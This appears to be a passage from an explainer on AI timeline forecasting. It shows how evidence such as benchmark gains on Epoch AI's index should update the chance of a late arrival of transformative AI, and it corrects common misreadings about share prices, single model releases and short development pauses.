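Rapid gains in AI's abilities are evidence against a late world. Suppose a 20-point gain on Epoch AI's index in one year has a 30% chance in late worlds and a 45% chance in others. Seeing that gain would bring the 49% back down to 39%, almost where the foundation began. Even a gain that large is only weak evidence against the plateau in the running example, because that plateau doesn't start until 2030.

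### Common misreadings

Share prices are a poor measure of AI progress, though some people treat them as one. Nvidia's shares fell 8% on 4 December, the day after a Senate committee questioned its chief executive, and CoreWeave's fell 12%, according to Forlini. Neither fall is evidence of what AI can do. The best score on Epoch AI's index had reached a record less than three weeks earlier. The rise in Anthropic's shares since their sale also doesn't show that transformative AI is close.

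One weak product is also not enough to show a plateau. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were mostly negative, and found it brilliant on hard problems but poor at working out what users wanted. At Every, a 30-person company that tested it, nobody who tried it switched back to it. But some mathematicians were delighted, and Google released a well-received model the same month. Evidence of a plateau would require the best models from every developer to stop improving for a year or more.

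A better warning sign would be customers refusing to pay more for better models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. If the same became true of science and engineering, developers would have less reason to fund the next generation.

People can also mistake a short pause for a long one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than two months after its halt in late September. Even if every developer had stopped completely for two months, the best score would have been only about 2.3 points below trend, which is within the margin of error. In the running example, a pause has to last about 15 years to make AI late, even if it also slows research.
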